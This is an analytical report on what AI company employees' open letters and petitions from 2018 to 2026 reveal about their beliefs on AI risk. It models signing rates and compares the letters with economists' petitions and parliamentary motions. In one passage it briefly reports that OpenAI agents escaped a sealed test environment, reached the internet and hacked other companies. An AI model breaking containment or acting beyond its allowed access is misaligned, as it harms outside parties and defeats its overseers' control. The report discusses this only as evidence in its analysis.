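# What Employee Open Letters and Petitions Show About Risk Beliefs Inside AI Companies

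## The letters, the companies and the question

Since 2018, employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have signed a series of open letters and petitions about their employers' work. The subjects have included weapons contracts, the firing of a chief executive, confidentiality agreements, a California safety bill and the speed of AI development. Comparing even two of the letters shows that signatures are an unreliable gauge of how worried staff are about AI, although journalists, legislators and campaigners often use them as one.

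On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of 20 November, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors who were holding out reversed the decision and resigned. The Financial Times attributed the count to unnamed people with direct knowledge, in a story carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press had a copy with signatures from a majority of the staff, but could not confirm that every signer worked at OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

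On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. That evening Andrew Trask counted each company's signatories on the website and divided by its LinkedIn headcount. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026): 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI, 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, and about 4 per cent across all three. LinkedIn headcounts are imprecise, so these percentages are approximate, but no plausible correction would bring them near 97 per cent.

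A letter's signing rate is its signatures divided by the eligible pool, meaning everyone who was free to sign. The petition for Altman had a signing rate more than twenty times that of *Pacing the Frontier*. Yet the petition probably reveals less about what its signers thought of AI's dangers, because they were objecting to the way the directors had fired Altman. Employees could sign it whether they expected AI to end in catastrophe or found the idea silly. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* meant agreeing that there is "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems.

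Outsiders would like to learn from these documents how many people at each company hold each view of the danger, and not only the average view, which can be badly misleading. Suppose that every employee at one company puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, while at another a tenth of the staff are certain it will happen and the rest give it no chance at all. Both companies average 10 per cent, but the first has widespread, mild worry and the second has a small, alarmed minority. An outsider would need to know which company was which to predict what either workforce would do next.

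### The companies and their letters

In this report, an AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks across many fields. The main ones are OpenAI; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google, whose AI work centres on Google DeepMind; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People in the industry call them "frontier" companies or labs, the frontier being the most capable models at a given time. John Schulman, the first name on the *Pacing the Frontier* list, is chief scientist of a smaller firm, Thinking Machines. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta account for all but 18 of the 1,134 signers in a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*).

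An open letter is addressed to someone but published for everyone to read. A petition is a request to someone who can grant it, and its force comes largely from the number of signatures. Staff at AI developers have used the two forms almost interchangeably, and some of their documents are strictly neither, such as *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that ends with a request. The addressees also vary. Google employees wrote to their chief executive in 2018, OpenAI's staff wrote to their board in 2023, and the signers of 2026 turned to the US government.

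Signing works differently from letter to letter. Some letters circulate inside one company before the press hears of them, while others are posted on a public website where staff of many companies can sign. Organisers may accept former employees, and they may let people sign without publishing their names, as 267 of the 1,134 first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did.

Six letters supply the main evidence.

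| Letter | Date | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, Google | April 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon AI project and never build warfare technology | More than 4,000 |
| OpenAI petition | 20 November 2023 | Board to resign and reinstate Altman | 747 |
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | 4 June 2024 | Let staff raise risk concerns without retaliation | 13 |
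| Statement on SB 1047, a California AI bill | 9 September 2024 | Support for the bill | About 120 |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, Google and OpenAI | Late February 2026 | Refuse military demands on mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | 1,324 by 2 August 2026 |

Most of these totals were still changing when they were reported. The New York Times found more than 3,100 signatures on the Maven letter while it was still circulating inside Google; the larger figure comes from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). *We Will Not Be Divided* had a little over 200 signers on 27 February 2026, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported nearly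 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported almost a thousand. The total for *Pacing the Frontier* is the one software developer Simon Willison quoted five days after publication (Willison, 2026). The SB 1047 count comes from Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) and includes both current and former staff.

### Why outsiders want to know what staff believe

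Some employees see AI systems months before the public does, and some see systems that the public never gets. This access was the basis for *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a letter from thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the various risks are. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signers argued that current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account as long as no government oversees them effectively.

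The signatories were asking for protection for people like themselves, which gave them a reason to play up the value of inside knowledge. Three events in 2026 still support their claim, because some employees knew about each one before the public did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists all three. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. In July OpenAI reported that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies.

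Inside knowledge is uneven and limited. A company's headcount includes recruiters and salespeople, who may know little more about an unreleased model than a newspaper reader does. Knowing today's systems well is also a different skill from predicting next year's, as two Google employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged in their published comments. Matthew Rahtz had worked on evaluating AI capabilities for three years and was still shocked by the recent pace of progress. Stephanie Chan, after a decade in the field, reported being surprised every few months, however often the predictions were revised. Staff are probably very good judges of what the models can do now. But risk beliefs are mostly forecasts, and staff have a smaller advantage in forecasting catastrophe.

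Incentives make the testimony even harder to weigh. Employees whose pay and shares depend on a company's success stand to lose by calling its product dangerous, so their warnings are more credible than the same warnings from a rival or a campaigner. But it is also flattering for a company's staff to believe that their technology may soon be too powerful to control, and Mowshowitz notes that some opponents dismissed the 2026 statement as profit-seeking or delusion. A single signature seldom shows which of these influences was stronger.

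Advocacy groups and politicians have called for regulation despite these doubts. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding federal safety standards. The letter, posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" and that summer's incidents as grounds for action. Its signers complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models can do. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that senior Democrats demanded new restrictions on AI in November, in response to news of safety alarms inside the companies.

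Such debates can omit details of what employees signed. TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* reports the senator's request for a pause alongside the news that more than 1,200 employees had called for support for an international effort to slow frontier AI. The employees had asked, more cautiously, for the tools to control the pace if that became necessary, a condition that Nolan (2026) included in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, concluded that many employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon and "are terrified of what might happen next". The same article praises the drafting because people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". If the text suits people with many different views of the risk, the signatures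 alone cannot establish that the signers are terrified, though the comments some of them added may.

### Risk beliefs, moral objections and policy preferences

A signature can express at least three attitudes, and a person can easily hold one without the others. A risk belief is a view of how likely serious harm from AI is and how severe it would be. A moral objection is a judgement that some use of AI is wrong, however likely an accident is. A policy preference is a wish for a company or government to do a particular thing.

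Risk beliefs differ in the kind of harm they concern. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct them. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment were a small-scale example of a system acting outside the limits its makers had set. *A Right to Warn* describes the most extreme outcome, in which losing control of autonomous systems leads to human extinction. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do harm, which can happen even when the system works exactly as its user intends. The staff who backed SB 1047 wrote mainly about misuse, giving as examples wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

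An employee can worry about misuse but not about loss of control, or the reverse, and the remedies differ. Restricting who may use a model does a lot to prevent misuse but doesn't stop a model from misbehaving in its developer's own test environment. Some harms can fall under either heading, depending on who started them. Breaking into a company's network is misuse if a criminal told the model to do it, and loss of control if an agent did it unprompted during a test. Both take the same skill, which is one reason an alarming capability can increase both worries at once.

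Employees can object to a project on moral grounds without forecasting what AI will do. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video imagery and could have improved the targeting of drone strikes. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and that it could not outsource moral responsibility for its technologies. One way to tell such an objection from a risk belief is to ask whether the signer would relax on learning that the system worked perfectly. Someone afraid of losing control of AI would, but someone who thinks a company should have no part in killing would not, and might even mind more. The test also applies to *We Will Not Be Divided*. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the signers wanted their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon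 permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Making a surveillance system flawless would not remove the objection to mass surveillance. The demand for human oversight of killing is more ambiguous, since a person might make it on principle or because they believe the models make mistakes.

Even the Maven letter combined moral and business arguments. Its signers warned that the project would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, so an employee who cared only about those concerns could have signed it.

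Policy preferences also depend on judgements about whether a remedy would work and what its drawbacks would be. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would slow innovation. A person can accept everything the bill's supporters wrote about biological weapons and still agree with OpenAI about the bill. A person can also want a remedy without having a firm view of the danger. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* but said he did not know whether or when slowing AI development might be necessary. He argued that it would be negligent to have no plan for how to do it.

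Other signers of that statement had very different views. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, described a world "locked in a deadly race" in which people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at the same company, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and looked forward to many kinds of superintelligent AI living alongside people, but signed because coordination might prevent unlikely but extreme outcomes. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, speaking as a foreign national, said that American support for the effort mattered to the liberties of the free world and to everyone's prosperity.

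## What a signature count can and cannot show about beliefs

Most signers leave no comment, so outsiders who want to know what a workforce believes usually have to start from the number of signatures. An employee has to hear of the letter, form a view of its text and decide whether to sign, and people drop out at every stage. We can use a simple model that treats these stages separately to work out which beliefs could have produced a given count.

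### From agreement to signature

Take one letter at one company. Four quantities, each between 0 and 100 per cent, determine the signing rate:

- *r* (reach) is the share of the eligible pool that hears of the letter in time to sign it.
- *a* (agreement) is the share that agrees with the text.
- *w* (willingness) is the share of those who agree that is willing to sign.
- *f* (false signatures) is the share of those who disagree that signs anyway, perhaps to please colleagues or after skimming the text.

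The signing rate, *s*, is then

s = r[a·w + (1 − a)·f]

Inside the brackets, a·w is the proportion who agree and sign, and (1 − a)·f is the proportion who disagree and sign. Multiplying by *r* leaves out everyone who never heard of the letter. For simplicity, the formula uses the same reach for supporters and opponents, although organisers usually begin with friends who share their views. If nobody who disagrees signs, only the reach among supporters affects the count.

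Suppose Company A and Company B each have 1,000 eligible employees, half of whom agree with a letter, and that no one who disagrees signs it. At Company A, the letter spreads through an internal chat channel and reaches 500 people. Of the 250 who agree, 40 per cent sign, giving 100 signatures. At Company B, it spreads by word of mouth and reaches 300 people, of whom 150 agree. Only 20 per cent of those sign because the chief executive has criticised the letter, giving 30 signatures. The product r·w is 20 per cent at Company A and 6 per cent at Company B, and the signing rates are 10 and 3 per cent. A journalist could easily conclude that support was about three times as common at Company A, although half the employees agreed with the letter at both companies.

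A company where more employees agree with a letter can even have a lower signing rate. If 80 per cent agree and r·w is 5 per cent, the signing rate is 4 per cent, whereas 30 per cent agreement and an r·w of 40 per cent give a rate of 12 per cent. Comparing signing rates amounts to comparing agreement only if the letter reached supporters equally well at both companies and they were equally willing to sign. Anthropic's rate on *Pacing the Frontier* was about three times OpenAI's, and we cannot tell from the formula alone how much of that gap came from a difference in opinion.

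### The range of beliefs behind one rate

When *f* is zero, agreement must be at least as high as the signing rate, because *r* and *w* cannot exceed 100 per cent. It could also be far higher. A signing rate of 10 per cent could mean that a tenth of the staff agreed and all of them heard of the letter and signed it, or that everybody agreed but only one person in ten both heard of the letter and was willing to sign.

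Other information can narrow this range. If 10 per cent of staff signed the letter and only half had heard of it, at least 20 per cent of those who had heard of it agreed with it. An upper limit requires a minimum for r·w, the share of supporters who hear of the letter and sign it. If that share is normally at least a quarter, a 10 per cent signing rate means that no more than 40 per cent of staff agreed. Outsiders seldom know either figure.

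High rates have a different weakness. A rate of 96 per cent, close to that of the petition for Altman, could come from a workforce that agreed almost to a person. It could also come from one in which nobody agreed and 96 per cent signed under pressure. Without some limit on *f*, even near-unanimity sets no lower bound on agreement. If at most a share F of those who disagree would sign, the bound is

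a ≥ (s − F) / (1 − F)

If 96 per cent of employees sign a letter, at least 92 per cent agree with it, provided that no more than half of the dissenters would sign. That minimum falls to 60 per cent if nine in ten dissenters would sign, and to zero if 96 per cent would. A near-unanimous letter is good evidence of agreement in a workplace where dissenters feel comfortable not signing. With a signing rate of 10 per cent, however, the minimum falls to zero if only a tenth of dissenters would sign.

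False signatures can arise without any pressure. *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg et al., 2010) used signed statements and authorship of a major international report to sort 1,372 climate researchers into those convinced and those unconvinced that human emissions caused most recent warming. Only three landed in both groups, and two of those had mistakenly added themselves to a statement they did not support. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, 12 of the 105 listed signatories of the 1995 Leipzig Declaration, which disputed the scientific consensus on climate change, denied signing it.

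Campaigners can also mislead by publishing a count with no denominator. The Oregon Petition, another document disputing the climate consensus, gathered 31,487 names. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, compared that with the roughly 10.6 million Americans whose science degrees would have qualified them to sign, and calculated a signing rate of 0.29 per cent. The organisers never disclosed how many people they had canvassed, so the petition's reach is unknown. Skeptical Science is right that the signatories are a tiny fraction of those eligible, but the model applies to unwelcome petitions too, so the low rate does not prove that only 0.29 per cent of science graduates shared the petition's doubts. Surveys of climate researchers are far better evidence of what experts think.

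### When a count should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a signature count should change an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with the odds between two possible distributions of belief among employees and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the count under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. If the two probabilities are about equal, the ratio is close to one and the odds should barely change, even if the count is large.

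Recall the two imaginary companies with the same average belief, one where everyone is mildly worried and a divided one where a tenth of staff are alarmed. Suppose an observer thinks a real workforce is equally likely to resemble either. A letter then appears stating that there is a real risk of catastrophe, and between 4 and 6 per cent of the staff sign it. Everyone at the mildly worried company would agree with the letter, but only a tenth of staff at the divided one would. If nobody signed without agreeing, then r·w, the proportion of people agreeing with the letter who sign it, must have been 4 to 6 per cent if the workforce is mildly worried and 40 to 60 per cent if it is divided.

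How the observer should react depends on what they already believed about r·w. The table shows three sets of assumptions, each with every value in its stated range equally likely.

| Assumed range of r·w | Chance of this count if mildly worried | Chance of this count if divided | Effect on the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 per cent in both cases | 2 per cent | 20 per cent | Odds become 10 to 1 that the workforce is divided |
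| 0 to 25 per cent in both cases | 8 per cent | 0 | Certain that the workforce is mildly worried |
| 0 to 10 per cent if mildly worried, 0 to 100 per cent if divided | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | No change |

The same count supports opposite conclusions in the first two rows. The last row is probably the most realistic, because someone certain of catastrophe has a stronger reason to sign than someone who thinks the chance is one in ten. In that case, you can't tell from the count which kind of workforce it is.

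A letter making a more extreme claim would better distinguish the mildly worried company from one with an alarmed minority. Nobody at the mildly worried company would agree that catastrophe is more likely than not, so a substantial number of signatures on a letter saying so would point to an alarmed minority, regardless of how many supporters had heard of the letter. By contrast, people could sign the petition to reinstate Altman whatever they thought of AI's dangers, so its likelihood ratio is close to one.

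### Why not signing is weak evidence

Signing a letter is much stronger evidence of agreement than not signing is of disagreement. Suppose half the staff at Company A agree with the letter, 20 per cent of those who agree sign it, and no one who disagrees does. If an observer knows nothing else about an employee who has not signed, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the employee agrees only from 50 to 44 per cent. At Company B, where 6 per cent of supporters sign, it falls to 48 per cent. Even if 1 per cent of the dissenters at Company A who heard of the letter signed it, a signer there would have a 98 per cent chance of agreeing.

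Anderegg and colleagues counted 619 contributors to the scientific volume of a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and assumed that these contributors accepted the report's central finding about human emissions. Yet only 117 of them, or 19 per cent, had signed any of the four public statements that the study used to identify convinced researchers. One had signed a sceptical statement. It would be a mistake to count the 81 per cent who did not sign as doubters. Some may have objected to the policies the statements recommended, and Anderegg and colleagues point out that some employers forbid staff to sign such documents and that some people refuse on principle.

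People who have taken a public position also skip chances to repeat it. About 65 per cent of the signers on each side of the climate study had not signed another statement in the same set.

David Henderson, an economist who signs more petitions than almost anyone in the profession, wrote on the economics website Econlib (2010) that he refuses to sign if he disagrees with an important statement in the text, even when he favours the conclusion, or if he finds the argument misleading. He opposed a tax on California's oil producers but turned down a petition against it. The organisers had argued that the tax would raise petrol prices for Californians, which he thought misleading because oil trades on a world market. Anyone who took his missing signature as support for the tax would have been wrong. Tyler Cowen wrote in *Economists’ petitions* (2010), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that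 he generally disliked signing petitions, partly because "I don't understand the game I am playing in doing so".

### What economists' petitions revealed

Researchers can learn much more from signatures when they have many letters and can track the same people across them. Hedengren, Klein and Milton (2010), in *Economist Petitions*, did this for American economists. They gathered 35 petitions from 1994 to 2009, with 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. They classed 15 petitions as "liberty-augmenting", such as those opposing trade protection, and 13 as "liberty-reducing", such as those supporting a higher minimum wage. The other seven fit neither group. They then counted how many petitions of each kind each person had signed.

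Economists who signed many petitions almost always kept to one side. In an article for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Klein and Hedengren reported that the 63 economists who had signed at least eight free-market petitions contributed 564 signatures to that side and five to the other. The 102 who had signed at least four interventionist petitions contributed 461 signatures to their side and sixteen to the free-market one. Of the 589 economists with at least three free-market signatures, only one also had three interventionist ones. Klein and Hedengren said they had classified the petitions before seeing these results, which makes it less likely that they sorted them to fit the pattern.

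Signatures can evidently track lasting opinions, at least among people who sign repeatedly. Most signers don't, as only 818 economists, about 14 per cent of those who signed any of the 28 classified petitions, signed three or more on either side. Klein and Hedengren limited their conclusion to economists "who like to sign petitions". Even the 63 enthusiasts signed, on average, only about nine of the fifteen free-market petitions. Some of the gaps will reflect disagreement, and others will be petitions they never saw or declined for reasons like Henderson's.

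Adding up the signatures on economists' petitions would have given a misleading picture of the profession. Free-market petitions attracted almost twice as many signatures as interventionist ones. Yet *Political Language in Economics* (Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, 2024) cites a study of California voter registrations in which Democrats outnumbered Republicans among economists by 2.8 to 1. Party is an imperfect guide to views on markets, and some Democrats sign free-market petitions about trade. Still, the totals point in opposite directions, and a likely reason is a difference in how actively each side organises.

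Beyer and Pühringer (2022) later examined this imbalance in *Divided We Stand*, using 68 petitions from 2008 to 2017 with 5,723 signatories. They linked petitions that shared signers and let an algorithm find the clusters, without first sorting the petitions by content. Among economists who had signed at least two petitions, the algorithm found a conservative cluster, a liberal cluster in the American sense, and a mixed cluster. On fiscal policy, the ratio of liberal to conservative signers was much lower than surveys of economists' politics would suggest. They thought that the organisers of conservative petitions might be better at mobilising signers, or that conservative economists might be keener to sign.

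When the sample included only the 631 economists who had signed five or more petitions, the mixed cluster disappeared, leaving two opposed camps. Two of the largest petitions, on the benefits of immigration and on auctioning carbon permits, drew more than half of their signers from people who had signed nothing else in the collection. Frequent signers are probably more polarised than the profession as a whole, while petitions with broad appeal attract people who sign no others. An analyst who studies only repeat signers will therefore tend to overestimate how divided a group is.

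Jelveh and colleagues used the earlier collection of petitions to check whether signatures match political behaviour elsewhere. They matched signers to American Economic Association membership lists and campaign donation records, using software that tolerates spelling differences, and checked the matches by hand. They then compared which side's petitions each economist had signed more often with which party the economist had donated to more often. Among 238 economists with a clear leaning on petitions and at least some donations, 164 leaned left on both measures, 73 leaned right on both, and one had donated equally to both sides.

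This is strong evidence that the direction of a person's signatures is meaningful, but the number of signatures is harder to interpret. Jelveh and colleagues did not treat it as a measure of how partisan someone was, because how often someone signs might depend on their professional networks. An economist whose colleagues organise petitions is asked to sign more often, and the same must be true of an engineer whose team-mates write open letters.

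### Separating opinion from the habit of signing

The British House of Commons has an unusually rich record of signatures in its Early Day Motions, non-binding statements that Members of Parliament (MPs) table on any subject and other MPs can sign. In a 2005 blog post, *British Ideal Points*, the political scientist Mike Kellermann explained why he preferred these signatures to votes for estimating MPs' political positions. When he applied a standard statistical model to votes, it placed known radical left-wingers in the middle of the political spectrum, because pressure from party whips overwhelmed MPs' own preferences. Whips do not control signatures on motions. By analogy, a letter that management openly supports resembles a whipped vote, and one that employees start themselves is closer to an Early Day Motion.

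Signatures created a new difficulty, because an MP can sign a motion but has no way to register opposition to it. Kellermann therefore added a cost of signing for each MP. In slightly rearranged form, the model has an MP sign when

(x − p)² − (x − m)² + c + e > 0

Here *x* is the MP's position on a left–right scale, *p* is existing policy and *m* is the policy the motion proposes. The two squared terms measure how much closer the motion is to the MP's position than existing policy is. The cost term, *c*, is negative for a reluctant signer, and *e* is random.

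Suppose two MPs are both at −0.6 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), existing policy is at 0.5, and a motion is at −0.5. The motion's advantage for each MP is 1.21 − 0.01, or 1.2. Ignoring the random element, an MP with a signing penalty of −0.3 signs and one with a penalty of −1.5 does not, although their opinions are identical.

The model can distinguish a reluctant signer from an opponent because MPs table well over 1,000 motions a year. An MP who signs very little on any subject must be reluctant to sign in general, whereas one who signs plenty of motions but avoids the left's probably disagrees with the left. Kellermann also had to assume that sponsors table motions close to their own positions, since signatures alone would not have been enough to locate the motions on the scale. Kellermann (2012) reported in *Estimating Ideal Points in the British House of Commons* that the published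 version of the model put the parties, and members within them, in the expected order and successfully predicted votes. Imperial College London's *Computational Politics* describes the motions as data that reflect MPs' "genuinely held beliefs". That may be fair for the motions an MP has signed, but unsigned motions also reflect reluctance to sign.

Researchers with access to the people concerned can measure willingness to sign directly. Giebler, Giesseke and colleagues built a petition into a survey of European voters in 2024 to compare respondents' views on migration and climate change with their readiness to support a petition on those issues. An equivalent survey inside an AI developer would give an estimate of *w* and therefore a much narrower range for agreement.

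### Comparing names across AI letters

Applied to AI developers, the economists' method could help distinguish moral objections from risk beliefs. Someone who signed *We Will Not Be Divided* but not *Pacing the Frontier* may object to military uses without worrying much about losing control of AI. The method needs published names, a reliable way to tell apart people who share a name, and many letters that the same people could have signed. It also needs letters that take opposing positions, since the striking result for economists was that signers did not sign letters on both sides.

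AI employees have left a much thinner record. About a quarter of the first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. Only Google staff could sign the Maven letter, and only OpenAI staff could sign the petition for Altman, so no one who stayed at one company could have signed all six of the main letters. Five of the six call for restraint in using or developing AI, or for the freedom to warn about it, and the sixth concerns a chief executive's job. Employees who think the dangers are exaggerated had no letter among the six that expressed their view.

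Two overlapping lists can provide a rough estimate of how many people agree, by the method biologists use to count fish. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and see what proportion of a second catch has tags. Suppose that 100 employees sign one letter, 60 sign another with much the same message, and 20 sign both. A fifth of the first letter's signers also sign the second. If a fifth of everyone who agrees does so, the 60 signatures represent about 300 supporters. This assumes that supporters who sign one letter are no more likely than the rest to sign the other. Habitual signers increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, so 300 would be closer to a minimum than a best guess.

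Google and OpenAI staff could sign both *We Will Not Be Divided* in February and *Pacing the Frontier* in July. A small overlap between the two lists would prove little, since most supporters of any letter never sign it. If every February signer agreed with the July statement but r·w, the share of supporters who sign, was 10 per cent, nine in ten of them would still be missing from the July list. A better test is to compare the February signers' rate of signing in July with that of their colleagues. About 3 per cent of OpenAI staff and 2 per cent of Google staff signed in July, so a rate of 15 per cent among the February signers would show that the same people tend to sign both. They might do so because people with one concern tend to have the other, or because they sign most petitions they see. To tell which, an analyst would need the names on a third staff petition unrelated to AI, such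 as one about pay or office working.

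## Letters against weapons and surveillance work

The oldest and most-signed of the six main letters protested a military contract. Employees of Google and OpenAI have signed several more like it. Each time they asked a company to refuse certain customers or certain uses of its technology, which a person can want whether they believe the risk of losing control of AI is high, low or nonexistent.

### Project Maven

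The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. By the end of that year, people had labelled about 150,000 images by hand, which contractors used to train software that picked out objects for an analyst to check. Google's share of the work was worth about $9 million, a small sum for a company with annual revenue of more than $100 billion.

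Some Google staff had complained internally before the April 2018 letter appeared. Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The letter's signers replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

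The forecast in their reply to Greene was right. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over the work after Google left. The current system lets operators choose targets, match them with available weapons and send orders to fire. The Washington Post reported that it helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. But the signers had predicted how the Pentagon would use software that worked, and they could have made the same prediction about a better bomb sight.

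About 4,000 employees signed, almost 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 people who worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, that spring. The technology site Gizmodo reported that about a dozen people resigned, for reasons ranging from the ethics of drone warfare to a sense that executives had stopped listening to staff.

In June 2018 Greene told employees that Google would not renew the contract. Days later the company published its AI Principles, which included promises not to develop technology designed to cause harm or for surveillance that violated international norms, according to a 2026 TechRadar article. Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The signers, a twentieth of the workforce, had asked for more than this, but they had won a concession. Dropping the contract cost Google little and the engineers were hard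 to replace, so the concession is poor evidence of what the other 95 per cent thought.

### The pledge that Google withdrew

Later protesters could quote the AI Principles. In a 2024 letter, which Time magazine reported that August, Google DeepMind staff argued that involvement with armed forces contradicted the principles and damaged DeepMind's standing as a leader in responsible AI. They wanted the company to investigate whether militaries and arms makers were using DeepMind's technology through Google's cloud business, cut off any that were, and create a body to prevent such use in future. They stressed that they were not taking a position on any particular conflict.

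Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defended the new version in a blog post arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI.

The change also affected what an outsider could infer from a signature. While the pledge stood, an employee with no objection to military work could sign a protest because they thought a company should keep its word. That reason was much weaker once the pledge was gone in February 2025, so signers of later letters were more likely to be objecting to the work itself.

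### We Will Not Be Divided

The biggest protest letter across several companies began with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, though Anthropic's staff could not sign it. Anthropic had been supplying Claude to US national security agencies, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight.

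Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His department threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would force military contractors to cut ties with it. It also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic adapt its model to military needs. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

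By then the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and employees of the two companies had started *We Will Not Be Divided*. They accused the department of trying to split the companies by making each fear that its rivals would back down. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. The signatures were therefore meant to inform colleagues and rival companies as well as to pressure executives. The request was narrow. The signers hoped their leaders would "continue to refuse" the two uses Anthropic had ruled out.

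Lee (2026), a reporter at Business Insider, counted 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI on 27 February. Lee reported that the organisers accepted current and former employees, checked that signers had worked where they claimed, and let them stay anonymous. This check makes an anonymous signature more trustworthy than an unverified pseudonym, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the signer was a research scientist or a sales manager. Engadget reported that about half of the signers had attached their names when the total had passed 450.

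The two companies' numbers soon diverged. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), a blog post that took its figures from the letter's website, gives 573 Google and 93 OpenAI signers on 28 February and describes all of them as current employees. In about a day, the Google number had more than tripled and the OpenAI number had doubled. In early March, Imustaskforhelp reported seeing 98 OpenAI names in the Hacker News thread *What will OpenAI employees do now who have signed notdividedorg petition*. This is only a forum user's count, but if it is roughly right, Google staff added nearly all of the later signatures and made up about 800 of the almost 900 signers that Fortune reported on 10 March.

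OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon, on looser terms than Anthropic had wanted, just before the war with Iran began on 28 February. After that, its employees could hardly ask their leaders to "continue to refuse". Some may also have decided that signing had become riskier, or the most motivated people may have signed on the first two days. The signature counts fit all three explanations, none of which requires that OpenAI's staff cared less about surveillance in March than in February.

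The organisers remarked that the signers probably held diverse views, and the request was compatible with many of them. It did not oppose military AI in general. Anthropic, the company the signers were supporting, had been a Maven contractor, and the version of Maven that the US used against Iran ran on Claude. Employees could sign whether they thought Google had been right to leave Maven in 2018 or should have stayed, and they did not need an opinion on whether AI might one day resist human control.

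### The 2026 letters inside Google

During the dispute, more than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking that Google adopt the same two limits for its Gemini models, according to The Decoder, which cited The New York Times. Dean had already publicly supported Anthropic's position. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, organised a petition asking Dean to fight, and more than 250 DeepMind employees signed it. Turner describes this in a short version of his essay on leaving the company, posted under the name turntrout. Dean also agreed to sign a court brief backing Anthropic, which had sued over the supply chain label. In August, a federal judge ruled that the government's blacklisting of Anthropic was illegal.

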